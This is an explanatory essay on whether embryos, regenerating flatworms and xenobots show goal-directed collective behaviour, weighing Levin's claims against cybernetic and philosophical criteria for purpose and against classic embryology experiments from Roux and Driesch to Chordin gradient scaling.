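# Do groups of cells pursue goals? The evidence from embryos, regenerating flatworms and xenobots

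## How cells build a body, and what is claimed about them

Morphogenesis is the process by which cells form a body with a definite shape, starting in most animals from a single fertilised egg. Biologists have studied it since the nineteenth century, largely by interfering with it. For example, *Embryonic regeneration by relocalization of the Spemann organizer during twinning in Xenopus* (Moriyama and De Robertis, 2018) describes cutting embryos of the clawed frog *Xenopus* in half at about the 4,000-cell stage. The halves often grew into identical twins, each a whole animal. *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments on loose tissue from frog embryos instead. Science News' *Frog skin cells turned themselves into living machines* reports that small clusters of skin cells, away from the embryo, grew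 into spheres that swim, push particles about and heal after a gash. These spheres, which are unlike anything found in a frog, are called xenobots.

*Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* shows that the skin cells form spheres without added DNA, chemical signals or any other outside influence. The halved embryo develops the usual anatomy from an unusual start, while the skin cells, which have an ordinary frog genome, form an anatomy that natural selection did not shape. Some biologists take both results as signs that groups of cells pursue goals. Others think that chemistry, mechanics and the normal behavior of tissue are enough to explain them.

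### From egg to body

A fertilised egg divides into two cells, then four, then eight; twelve rounds of doubling give about 4,000. Along the way the cells differentiate, which means they become different from one another, some turning into muscle and others into nerve or skin. Nearly all of them keep the same genome. A gene is a stretch of DNA that typically holds the instructions for a protein, and a cell makes that protein only while the gene is switched on. A muscle cell differs from a skin cell in which of its genes are on. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off. One transcription factor can turn on the gene for another, which can turn on a dozen more genes, so a brief event in an early embryo can have large and lasting effects.

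Cells with the same DNA come to differ partly because the contents of the egg are not uniform. *The Xenopus Oocyte System* explains that in the frog, some RNA molecules from the mother sit in particular regions of the egg, so the early divisions produce cells with different mixtures. The remaining differences come from signals. A cell can release a protein that spreads through the tissue and becomes less concentrated with distance. Cells near the source are exposed to a lot of it and switch on one set of genes, while cells further away are exposed to little and switch on another. Embryologists call this positional information, because a cell's behaviour comes to depend on its place in the body. Cells also affect one another by touch, by pulling, and by electric currents through gap junctions, which are small channels connecting the insides of neighbouring cells.

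Signals of this kind set up the body axes, the directions from head to tail and from back to belly. In the classic demonstration, in 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold moved a small piece of one amphibian embryo into another. The piece came from the lip of the blastopore, the opening through which cells fold into the interior. A second body axis formed around the graft, like a conjoined twin. *The Organizer and Its Signaling in Embryonic Development* reports that the folds that become the twin's nervous system consisted of the host's cells, so the graft had changed what its neighbours became. Embryologists named the lip region the organizer.

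To make a shape, cells must not only switch on genes but also divide, crawl, stretch, stick together or die in the right places. Gilbert and Rice, in *Principles of Differentiation and Morphogenesis*, describe a body that builds itself from the instructions in inherited DNA and the cell contents that interpret them. The Tufts University biologist Michael Levin (2023), in *Darwin's agential materials*, emphasizes that DNA codes for proteins and that anatomy comes only from what cells with those proteins then do. The two descriptions are compatible, and nobody in the dispute thinks that a gene contains a blueprint of a body part.

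Many animals can repeat parts of this process after an injury. In regeneration by new growth, or epimorphosis, cells close the wound, multiply and form a bud, the blastema, which grows into the lost part. A *Xenopus* tadpole regrows its tail this way in one to two weeks, including the spinal cord and muscle, though *Tail Tales* also describes stages at which it cannot. In remodelling, or morphallaxis, existing tissue changes its proportions or type, with little new growth. Planarians, which are small flatworms, do both. A fragment grows the head or tail it lacks, and its old tissue rescales to fit a smaller worm. Remodelling is harder to explain as a response to a wound because it alters parts that the cut didn't touch.

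### Regulative and mosaic development

Some embryos, unlike a frog's, cannot recover from being cut in half. In regulative development, an embryo that loses, gains or rearranges cells still forms a complete, normal body. In mosaic development, the early cells have fixed fates, so losing a cell leaves a part missing. According to *Quantifying Mosaic Development*, the contrast is clearest when an early embryo is cut in two, because a regulative embryo forms two small wholes and a mosaic embryo forms two halves. Early amphibian embryos are highly regulative and early sea squirt embryos are highly mosaic, yet they produce similar tissues from similar regions, so the finished anatomy doesn't show how an embryo would have responded to being cut.

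Biologists also use the words "mosaic" and "regulative" for single cells. In *Assessing the relative contributions of mosaic and regulatory developmental modes*, Song and Villoutreix (2025) call a cell's mode mosaic if the cell would have the same descendants outside the embryo, and regulative if its fate depends on its surroundings. They studied the roundworm *C. elegans*, in which every individual goes through the same sequence of divisions. This regularity alone does not show that the embryo is mosaic, although people had assumed it was. If every division repeats, each cell also has the same neighbours every time, so signals between neighbours could produce the regularity just as well. Song and Villoutreix compared the proteins in each cell with its ancestry and with its surroundings. They found a mosaic contribution in every tissue, and a regulative one that varied with tissue and age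 and never reached significance in the intestine. These are correlations and do not establish causes.

In other animals known for mosaic development, the fates of some cells are also not fixed from the start. Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, list comb jellies among the animals whose divided embryos cannot form whole animals. But Kremnyov, Lebedeva and colleagues (2026), in *A blastoporal organizer in a ctenophore*, found that a comb jelly has an organizer, so signals affect what at least some of its cells become. In the marine worm *Capitella*, a cell that normally forms no eye can form one after an experimenter destroys its eye-forming neighbour. *The trochoblasts in the pilidium larva break an ancient spiralian constraint* contrasts this result with the mosaic picture of such worms.

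Regulative embryos also have limits. One cell of a two-cell mouse embryo can often make a whole mouse, but many of these embryos fail before birth, according to *Developmental Plasticity Is Bound by Pluripotency*. Cells from the four- or eight-cell stage do not develop past implantation on their own, yet they can contribute to every tissue when grown with other embryonic cells. A cell's failure to make an animal alone is therefore weak evidence that its fate was fixed.

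Regulative development is one instance of equifinality, which means reaching the same end state from different starting states or by different routes. The halved frog embryo is an example of a different starting state. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, cites the kidney tubules of newts as an example of a different route. Eight to ten cells normally make up the wall of the tube in cross-section. If experimenters enlarge the cells, fewer of them form the same tube, and if the cells are enormous, a single cell bends round on itself to enclose the channel. Equifinality only describes results, so it does not by itself show that a system has a goal. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, though nobody supposes that it wants to be there. The bottom is an attractor, a state towards which a system moves from a range of starting states.

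### The claim about collective intelligence

Levin thinks that what embryos and regenerating animals do is different in kind from what the marble does. In the abstract of a talk, he proposes to think of the building of anatomy as "the behavior of a collective intelligence in anatomical morphospace". *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* defines morphospace as the space of possible shape configurations. This space has a great many dimensions, and each point in it is a whole anatomy, such as a one-headed worm or a two-headed worm. A growing body traces a path through the space. The target morphology, the anatomy at which growth and remodelling normally end, is a region of it.

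"Collective" means that the ability belongs to the group. *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* argues that no individual cell knows what a finger is, yet a salamander's cells rebuild the right number of fingers after an amputation. For "intelligence", Levin borrows the psychologist William James's definition, the ability to reach the same ends by different means. This definition is so modest that much of the claim follows almost immediately from equifinality, and nearly all the disagreement is about what counts as an "end".

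Levin and his co-workers mean these claims more literally in some texts than in others. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes cell groups as actively navigating towards the target morphology, but openly as a metaphor, like "pathways" or "genes for traits", which is useful because it suggests experiments from behavioural science. *Bioelectric networks* allows for a range, from hardwired sequences that resemble instinct to flexible problem-solving. Levin goes further in the TAME paper, where he declines to put mental words in quotation marks because he sees no sharp line between knowing and "knowing". He holds that experiment must settle how much agency a system has, and that the right description is the one that gives the best prediction and control. He also predicts that tissues could learn to build particular shapes through rewards and punishments. Such learning would be hard to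 reconcile with the rival view, and his laboratory was still testing the prediction when he wrote.

The rival view is that each cell follows local rules of chemistry and mechanics, and that anatomy results when very many cells do so at once. Levin attributes this view to most modern biologists and likens it to clockwork. He illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off according to four rules about their neighbours. Small shapes travel across the grid although no rule specifies them. Levin objects that in such a process causation runs only from the parts to the pattern, so anyone who wants a different pattern has to change the rules.

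This fits the Game of Life better than it fits an embryo as most embryologists would describe it. When a cell's fate depends on its neighbours' signals, and those signals depend on what the neighbours have become, the cell is part of a feedback loop. Levin grants that biologists find feedback everywhere. The disagreement is narrower than the image of clockwork suggests, and concerns whether anything in the group of cells represents the finished anatomy.

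The two frog experiments are also hard to reconcile. If a group of frog cells has the goal of building a frog, we would expect the result from the halved embryo but not the swimming ball. Levin answers that signals from the rest of the embryo normally keep the skin cells in a flat, passive layer, and that they behave differently when the signals stop. He may well be right, but then the supposed goal changes whenever the signals change, and we would expect the same behaviour if the cells were only responding to signals.

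### Robustness, error correction and goals

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three claims as one. The weakest is that the outcome is robust, meaning that the same anatomy appears nearly every time. A good photocopier is robust in this sense, and so is a roundworm embryo, whose cells divide in the same pattern in every individual.

A group of cells corrects errors if, after a disturbance, the cells depart from their usual course and the anatomy moves back towards normal. Sea urchins are a clear example. Hans Driesch showed in 1891 that separated cells of an early sea urchin embryo can each form a complete individual, and Suzuki and colleagues found that the front-to-rear axis of such an embryo becomes disordered and then recovers. The recovery depends on Wnt signalling, a system of chemical signals that intact embryos are thought to use to form the same axis. The embryo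 therefore corrects an error through a mechanism that biologists can name, and no part of that mechanism has to represent the complete animal.

A group of cells has a represented goal only if some state of the group stands for the finished anatomy, separately from its current anatomy, and what the cells do depends on the difference between the two. Levin accepts a requirement of this sort, saying that a system pursuing a goal must measure its present state, store a set point and act to reduce the gap between them. A thermostat does all of this, but a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after every push does not, because it has no set point. A represented goal could explain why a group corrects errors, and error correction could explain why the outcome is robust. But a robust outcome doesn't show that the group corrects errors, and error correction doesn't show that the group has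 a represented goal.

Popular accounts often infer a goal from the outcome. Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* describes tadpoles whose eyes and mouths start out in the wrong places and end up roughly where a frog's should be. It argues that preprogrammed movements would have left the adult face scrambled, so the cells "had an abstract goal". This overlooks a third possibility, that organs moving in response to cues from the surrounding tissue could also correct the face, with no goal for the face as a whole.

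### Five ways to interfere

Experimenters cannot decide between these claims by watching an undisturbed embryo, because a fixed series of steps, a self-correcting process and a stored goal would all produce the same animal. They have to disturb the cells, and what they learn depends on how they do it.

- **Rearranging:** they move cells or organs to the wrong places and remove nothing, to find out whether each part follows a course fixed in advance.
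- **Cutting:** they take part of the body away, to find out whether the remainder replaces what is missing and then stops.
- **Separating:** they break a body into single cells and let the cells come together again, to find out whether order can return once the old arrangement has gone.
- **Changing the end state:** they alter a signal or a voltage for a while and look for a different anatomy that persists after the treatment, which bears most directly on whether the group stores a target.
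- **Freeing from the body:** they take cells out of an embryo or an adult and leave them to themselves, to find out what the cells form without their usual neighbours.

*Quantitative Experimental Embryology* warns that dead cells left in the tissue may affect the survivors in ways that a clean removal would not. Two experiments that both "lose a cell" may therefore not test the same thing. Researchers can measure errors in a cut or rearranged animal against its normal anatomy, but xenobots, which form from freed cells, have no such standard. If xenobots form reliably, that is robustness. To call it the achievement of a goal, one would first have to say which shape would have counted as a mistake. Xenobots' makers also disagree about what a xenobot is. In *Biological Robots*, a joint essay by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Levin defines it as a proto-organism that forms by default, the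 roboticist Josh Bongard defines it as a set of trajectories through "frog attractor space", and Blackiston avoids the word.

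## Tests for goal-directed behaviour

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces a short essay by Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to this work. The essay helped to found the study of control in machines and animals, and its central idea is that a system has a purpose if it acts on its own errors. Levin's requirement that a goal-directed system compare its present state with a set point belongs to the same tradition, so the old arguments about torpedoes and thermostats are directly relevant to what we can conclude from embryos.

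### Purpose as control by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour through a series of divisions. It defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so even a thrown stone behaves. The stone's behaviour is passive because all the energy comes from the thrower. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy itself, and active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at some final condition. For example, a torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully. A clock fails this test because its hands do not move towards any final position, even though its maker had a purpose. A gun also fails, because it can be fired at random as readily as at a target.

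Purposeful behaviour can be divided further by whether signals from the goal alter it while it is under way. A snake sees the frog before it strikes, but the strike is too quick to correct, whereas the torpedo corrects its course as it moves. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this kind of correction negative feedback, meaning that the margin of error at each moment controls what the system does next in a way that reduces the error. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind, and rank the systems that show it by how well they predict. An amoeba merely follows a source, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

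Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, reuse this ranking as a scale for new organisms such as xenobots. They hold that only behavioural experiments, not anatomy or ancestry, can show where an organism belongs on it. Placing an organism by behaviour alone is difficult, because two things can move in exactly the same way although only one of them has negative feedback. The 1943 essay is meant to classify things purely by their inputs and outputs, yet whether a thing has negative feedback depends partly on its internal workings. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, therefore count the essay among the accounts that define goals by mechanism.

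### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) instead focused on a match between a response and the circumstances it meets, which he called directive correlation. A gun that tracks an aircraft is an example. The aircraft's position at one moment affects both where the gun points and where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Had the aircraft been further to the left, the gun would have pointed further to the left, and the shell would still have hit. The gun's aim and the aircraft's later position are directively correlated, with respect to a hit, if the shell would hit for a whole range of earlier positions and if only matching pairs of aim and later position produce a hit. Because the definition depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, nobody can confirm directive correlation by watching a single success.

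The philosopher Ernest Nagel, drawing on Sommerhoff's work, made persistence and plasticity the standard outward signs of a goal. A system shows persistence when it returns to a course towards an end state after a disturbance, and plasticity when it reaches the same end state from different starting points. The biologist Daniel McShea adopted both terms, and Lee and McShea quantified the two features.

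Their measure of persistence is the share of moves that bring the system closer to the goal, corrected for luck:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that go towards the goal, and R is the probability that a system moving at random would move towards the goal. On an open line, R is 0.5. A system that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of path length against starting distance from the goal. A system that goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and therefore a plasticity of 1. Detours that grow with the distance lower its plasticity.

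They tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria in a channel with an attractive chemical at one end. These bacteria alternate straight runs with random turns, and their runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Over most of the channel persistence was about 0.04, which means that about 52 of every 100 moves went towards the chemical. This bias is very small, but few biologists would hesitate to call the bacterium's search for food goal-directed.

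### A thermostat and a ball in a bowl

Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C controls a system that can both heat and cool a room, and the system works harder the further the temperature is from 20 °C. Someone opens a window until the room cools to 12 °C, then closes it. If the system halves the remaining error every ten minutes, readings taken at ten-minute intervals will be 12, 16, 18, 19 and 19.5 °C, and the errors will be 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 °C.

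Suppose a ball rests in a bowl of syrup, thick enough that the ball never overshoots, and someone pushes it 8 centimetres to one side. In a bowl of the right shape, it sinks back by half the remaining distance every second, so its distances from the bottom are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 centimetres. The two records are identical apart from the units. Both systems have a persistence of 1, because every move is in the right direction, and a plasticity of 1, because neither takes a detour. The ball scores much higher than the bacterium.

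This is not a problem for Lee and McShea, who built the measures for systems that people already agree to call goal-directed and offer no score above which a system has a goal. But an experimenter who shows persistence and plasticity in an embryo, however precisely, has shown properties that the ball also has.

| Test | Ball | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Returns after a disturbance | yes | yes |
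| Reaches the end from many starts | yes | yes |
| Acts more strongly when further away | yes | yes |
| Draws on its own energy supply | no | yes |
| Acts on a reading that someone can falsify | no | yes |
| Takes a new end state from a dial | no | yes |

The distinction between active and passive behaviour separates a ball in a bowl from a heating system. The ball rolls back down using energy from the hand that pushed it up the side, whereas the heating runs on mains power. But the distinction doesn't help with embryos, because every living cell burns its own fuel, whether or not it belongs to a group with a goal.

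Dependence on distance is not enough to show negative feedback, because the force on the ball also depends on distance. In this bowl, twice the displacement gives twice the force, whereas a simple on-off thermostat runs the heating at full power whether the room is one degree too cold or eight. Unlike the ball, the thermostat has a sensor. If a lamp beside it makes it read three degrees too high, the room will settle at 17 °C instead of 20 °C. The ball's resting place can't be shifted by a false reading, because gravity acts on the ball where it is and no part of the bowl registers its position.

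The dial also distinguishes the thermostat from the ball in a bowl, though less cleanly. Turning it to 23 degrees brings the room to 23 degrees with the same heater and wiring. Making the ball settle elsewhere requires reshaping or tilting the bowl, and tilting arguably leaves the bowl itself unchanged too. But tilting changes the forces on the ball directly, whereas the dial works only through the heater and has no effect on the room when the heater is unplugged.

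### Nagel's attempt to exclude the ball

Nagel saw that if every system that settles into equilibrium has a goal, then nearly everything has one and the word is useless. He therefore required that the variables governing the system be independent of one another, a condition he took from Sommerhoff, according to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022). His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the two vary together only because they are connected. Similarly, an unwired heater can give out any amount of heat at any room temperature. The ball in the bowl does not meet the condition, because its displacement fixes the force that pulls it back.

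It turned out to be very hard to state this condition so that it excludes the right things. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, goes through five versions:

- If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum hung from a rubber band qualifies, because its length changes with the local temperature.
- If it needs two independent forces that restore it, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies.
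- If those forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep mammalian blood at about 90% water, since each responds to the blood and not to the other.
- If the disturbance must be independent of the restoring force, nearly every working goal-directed system fails, because its whole business is to match the one to the other.
- If the match must come from the system's own structure and not just from the laws of nature, which was Nagel's final version, the ball is back in. Smash the bowl and the match disappears, so the structure of the bowl had produced it.

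Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work, and that having a goal has something to do with value. Barandiaran and Rama suggest a possible source of such value in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, where they base an organism's norms on the activity by which it keeps itself going. A ball's return does not keep the bowl in existence, and a warm room does not maintain the thermostat, so neither system would have a goal by this standard. Every healthy embryo keeps itself going, so we could not use this standard to tell whether an embryo also aims at a particular anatomy.

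The smashed bowl refutes Nagel's condition as he worded it, but the bowl still lacks something the governor has, which is a part that corresponds to what is being regulated and can be altered separately. The spread of the governor's arms corresponds to the engine's speed, and an engineer can hold the arms still or bend them while everything else keeps running. Placing a lamp beside the thermostat tests for this difference, and the same kind of test could be done on living tissue.

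McShea's own solution was to look outside the system. In Lee and McShea's summary, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger "field" that steers it, such as the food gradient around a bacterium or the wall someone feels along to find a light switch in the dark. Because the field is present wherever the thing strays, it can always direct the thing back. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, adds that the thing must be partly free to wander, and that goal-directed behaviour arises somewhere between complete freedom and complete direction. The ball would presumably count as a poor case, because the bowl leaves it so little freedom. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) points out that this account does not involve intentions, and McShea and Babcock use field theory to dispute the usual line between systems that intend, seek or prefer and systems that cannot.

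Field theory makes it easy to call each cell in an embryo goal-directed, but rather difficult to say the same of the group. A cell that crawls up a chemical gradient is surrounded by a field that other cells have made. The embryo as a whole is surrounded by pond water, and nothing in the water specifies the shape of a frog.

### Goals that nobody reaches

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different objection in 1959, to the claim by Rosenblueth and colleagues that a goal-directed system needs signals from its goal. He pointed out that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, neither of which could have sent them signals. Lee and McShea report this argument and a related one that Douglas Ehring made against Nagel in 1984. Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to find some adjustment that achieves its goal, which rules out anyone who pursues something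 impossible.

The 1943 essay provides a basis for a reply. Its last page defines control through the difference between the system's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", and that final state doesn't have to exist. If a thermostat is set to 35 °C in a house whose heater can reach only 25 °C, the heater will run continuously without reaching the setting, but the difference between the reading and the setting will still control it. This reply requires the setting to be somewhere in the system, since it cannot come from the goal.

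A homing torpedo can follow the noise of a ship, but the adult frog does not exist while the embryo is forming, so it cannot guide the embryo's development. Any represented goal would therefore have to be in the embryo itself. An embryo that fails to recover from an injury may have had a goal but lacked the means to reach it, just as a thermostat may be unable to bring a room to its set temperature. Failure is therefore evidence against a goal only if the cells were otherwise able to make the repair.

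### Who names the goal?

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but argued that purpose is a physiological fact in at least one case. When we lift a glass of water, we choose the result, and the muscle contractions follow by themselves. That may be so, but an embryo, unlike a person, can't tell us what result it chose, if it chose one.

Nagel himself thought it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other behaviour always has an objective basis, or whether it often depends on the viewpoint and assumptions of whoever draws it. In a 1961 passage quoted by Suppes (2012) in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he recalls that physicists before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, each moving to its natural place. Physicists dropped this view when they had better theories. Okasha observes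 that participants in the debate nevertheless assumed they knew which cases were genuine, and tested their definitions against them. One of Nagel's genuine cases was a tadpole developing into a frog, but assuming that this development is goal-directed settles in advance the question that the embryo experiments are supposed to answer.

Bedau thinks that whether something has a goal doesn't simply depend on the observer. There are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and caring deeply about where a marble ends up does not give the marble a goal. Fields and Levin are much more permissive in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*. They allow several observers to propose different goals for the same system, and judge each proposal by Levin's practical standard of how much control it gives. This is reasonable as long as the proposals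 can fail. If observers could wait for the result and then call it the goal, every process, even a hot liquid cooling, would have a goal.

Experiments can help determine which goal an organism is pursuing. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that change depth during the day. Wright took their goal to be constant light and the benefit to be a constant oxygen level, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. In the wild, both explanations predict the same movements, but an experimenter can change the light alone with an artificial lamp and see whether the plankton follow the light or the oxygen. Okasha notes that Wright had some of the biology wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be something such as avoiding predators. The method is still sound, and when two candidate goals normally vary together, the experimenter has to change one without the other.

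### Five questions for an embryo

The debate leaves five questions that one can put to any group of cells.

1. **Does the group return after a disturbance?** This is persistence, from Sommerhoff and Nagel by way of McShea.
2. **Does it reach the end from many starts?** This is plasticity, and it has the same source.
3. **Does its action depend on its distance from the end?** Rosenblueth and colleagues made this the mark of purpose. The ball shows that one must also ask whether a signal carries the information.
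4. **Can someone change the end state while the machinery stays the same?** *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* finds the idea in early work on homeostasis, the regulation by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady: demands on a system can alter the value that it seeks.
5. **Is the end state defined only for the group?** This comes from Levin's claim that cell collectives have goals that their members lack.

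Suppose an embryo is just a row of 1,000 cells, of which 400 normally become head and 600 become trunk. Halfway through development, an experimenter removes 200 of the head cells, which lowers the head's share from 40% to 25%. She would then have to measure that share over time and compare it with the share in undisturbed embryos of the same age, because healthy embryos are changing too.

Suppose a researcher removes 200 head cells from an embryo with 400 head cells and 600 trunk cells, and the share of head cells later returns to 40%. The embryo may have grown 200 new head cells, or 120 trunk cells may have turned into head cells, giving 320 out of 800. The percentage is the same either way, so it does not show whether the group restores a number of cells or a proportion. The researcher can distinguish the two by fusing a pair of intact embryos, which gives 800 head cells and 1,200 trunk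 cells. The proportion is still normal, but there are twice as many of each type as usual. If the fused embryo stays like that, the group does not restore a fixed number of cells.

Testing for plasticity requires many embryos, because a single embryo could reach the normal form by luck. An experimenter would start some embryos with 5% head cells and others with 90%, shuffle the order of the cells in others, and record the conditions under which recovery fails.

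To test whether the response depends on distance from the target, she counts how many cells change type per hour when the share is 5 points too low and when it is 15 points too low. The ball would pass this test, so she also needs one equivalent to the lamp. Suppose head cells release a substance that stops trunk cells from becoming head cells. She adds some of it to an intact embryo while its cells can still change type. If the cells act on the signal, the embryo should end up with too small a head, even though it started out normal.

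To test whether the end state can change, a researcher treats an embryo briefly, washes the treatment out, and sees the head settle at 50% instead of the original 40%. The treatment may only have pushed the embryo into an abnormal shape from which it cannot recover, so she cuts it again. A return to 50% suggests that the end state has changed, while a return to 40% would mean that it has not. She must also check that the treatment has not altered the genes or the signalling system, because that would mean she had changed the mechanism itself rather than given the same mechanism a new end state.

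A group of cells can reach an end state that no single cell has, but this is weak evidence that the group pursues a goal. If a row of embryonic cells ends up 40% head, that proportion is a property of the row, not of any one cell. Temperature is likewise a property of the air in a room, not of any one molecule, and an unheated room still cools until it matches the street. A stronger test is whether the cells respond to the overall proportion or only to conditions in their own neighbourhood. An experimenter could assemble an embryo in which every cell has normal neighbours and normal local signals but the overall proportion is wrong. If the cells do nothing, they were responding only to local conditions. If they correct the proportion, information about the whole row must be reaching them, and the experimenter can look for what carries it.

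## Embryos that are halved, fused or rearranged

Embryologists were halving and rearranging embryos more than fifty years before Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote about purpose. The two most famous early results seemed to contradict each other.

### Roux's half embryo and Driesch's whole ones

In 1888 the German anatomist Wilhelm Roux pushed a hot needle into one of the two cells of a frog embryo. The injured cell died, and the other usually formed half an embryo, with only a left or a right side. Roux concluded that the first division had split the instructions for the body between the two cells. In 1891 Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos in seawater until the cells separated. At first each cell developed like half of an embryo. *Embryonic scaling* (Timoshina and Zaraisky, 2026) describes how such a cell forms an open cup, which then closes into a sphere. Driesch's spheres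 grew into small but complete larvae, and single cells from four-cell embryos could do the same.

The difference in method mattered more than the difference in animals. Roux left the dead cell attached, and it held the survivor in the position and shape of half an embryo. In 1910 J. F. McClendon removed one of the two cells of a frog embryo, and the other formed a small whole one. Contact with the dead cell was probably not the only obstacle. When T. H. Morgan repeated Roux's operation in 1895, he turned some of the eggs upside down, and several survivors formed whole embryos with the dead cell still attached, presumably because gravity had shifted the contents of the living cell.

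Driesch also rearranged embryos without removing anything. He pressed dividing sea urchin eggs between glass plates, which flattened the cells into a sheet and moved many nuclei into parts of the egg they would not normally occupy. Once he released the pressure, many of these embryos still became normal larvae. This was strong evidence against Roux's idea that the nuclei of different cells carry different instructions.

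Driesch argued that no machine could be cut into pieces and remain a complete machine in every piece, so something non-physical must direct development. He called it entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle. His argument works only if each piece has to contain a ready-made miniature of the whole. A bar magnet contains no such miniature, yet cutting it in half produces two complete magnets, each with a north and a south pole. An embryo is far more complicated than a magnet, and Driesch could fairly ask what physical process would do the same for a body. Biologists in the 1890s did not know, but their ignorance was not evidence for entelechy.

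### Cuts that embryos cannot repair

Driesch's results also depended on where his embryos came apart. A sea urchin egg has an upper (animal) pole and a lower (vegetal) pole, and its first two divisions run from pole to pole, like the cuts that quarter an apple. Each cell of a four-cell embryo therefore has both upper and lower material. The third division runs around the equator and separates the upper material from the lower.

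In the 1920s and 1930s the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius cut sea urchin embryos in half with fine glass needles. Halves cut from pole to pole became small complete larvae, as Driesch would have predicted. When he cut around the equator, the upper half formed only a hollow ball covered in cilia (tiny beating hairs), without a gut or skeleton. The upper region of a frog embryo, the animal cap, also forms a ciliated ball in culture. The lower half of the sea urchin embryo often became a larva with an oversized gut and stunted or missing arms. Timoshina and Zaraisky conclude that an embryo's recovery depends on keeping or rebuilding the information along its axis as well as on adjusting to a smaller size.

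Hörstadius then added four tiny cells from the bottom of another embryo to an isolated upper half. The combination could form a complete small larva, with a gut made from upper cells that normally never form gut. The upper cells were therefore able to make the repair, so their failure to do it alone is some evidence against a goal. Each had a full genome and could become gut, but did so only after a signal arrived from below. If the upper half had a stored plan of the whole larva, it could not act on that plan alone. The plan might instead have belonged to the whole embryo and been destroyed by the cut, but then four cells restored it, and signals are the only thing we know those cells supplied.

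Frog embryos have a similar weakness. If an experimenter separates the back half from the belly half at the start of gastrulation, when cells begin to fold inwards, the back half can become a small tadpole. The belly half, which lacks the organizer, forms a lump of belly tissue without a head or a spinal cord.

Mosaic embryos recover from even fewer cuts. In 1905 Edwin Conklin killed chosen cells of sea squirt embryos and found that the surviving cells formed roughly the parts they would have formed anyway. A larva that had lost the cells for one side lacked most of that side. Conklin's method had the same flaw as Roux's, in that the dead cells often stayed in place. In the 1940s Giuseppe Reverberi and Antonio Minganti avoided this problem by separating the four pairs of cells in an eight-cell sea squirt embryo. Most pairs still made only their usual tissues, but nervous tissue appeared only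 when two particular pairs stayed together. Sea squirt embryos therefore use some signals between cells, but they cannot generally replace lost parts.

### How half a frog embryo rescales

The back half of a frog embryo has to make a belly from cells that would normally have become something else. In the intact embryo, a signalling protein called BMP (bone morphogenetic protein) causes cells to form belly tissue where its signal is strong. The organizer, on the back side, releases Chordin, which binds and blocks BMP. Whether a cell forms back, flank or belly depends on how much BMP signal remains.

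A gradient of this kind does not automatically fit a smaller embryo. In the simplest case, Chordin spreads from its source while an enzyme destroys a fixed fraction of it per minute. Its concentration then falls with distance x:

C(x) = C₀ e^(−x/λ), where λ = √(D/k)

C₀ is the concentration at the source, D describes how fast Chordin spreads, and k describes how fast the enzyme destroys it. The concentration falls to about 37% of C₀ over the distance λ. Suppose an embryo measures 1 mm from back to belly, λ is 0.4 mm, and cells form back tissue wherever the concentration is above 37% of C₀. Back tissue then takes up 40% of the embryo. If the embryo is only 0.5 mm long and nothing else changes, back tissue still takes up 0.4 mm, which is now 80%. For back tissue to take up 40% again, λ must be 0.2 mm. If D stays the same, the enzyme has to destroy Chordin four times as fast.

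Inomata, Shibata and colleagues (2013), in *Scaling of Dorsal-Ventral Patterning by Embryo Size-Dependent Degradation of Spemann's Organizer Signals*, identified something that speeds up the destruction. The enzymes that cut Chordin belong to the Tolloid family, and a protein called Sizzled inhibits them. Cells make Sizzled where the BMP signal is strong, so it comes from the belly side, but it is stable and spreads widely. In their model, removing the belly has these effects:

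1. The embryo loses most of the cells that make Sizzled.
2. With less Sizzled present, Tolloid cuts Chordin faster.
3. Chordin no longer spreads as far, so its gradient becomes shorter and steeper.
4. At the edge furthest from the organizer, the BMP signal rises, and the cells there start to form belly and to make Sizzled.
5. The new Sizzled slows Tolloid, and the gradient settles at a length that fits the smaller embryo.

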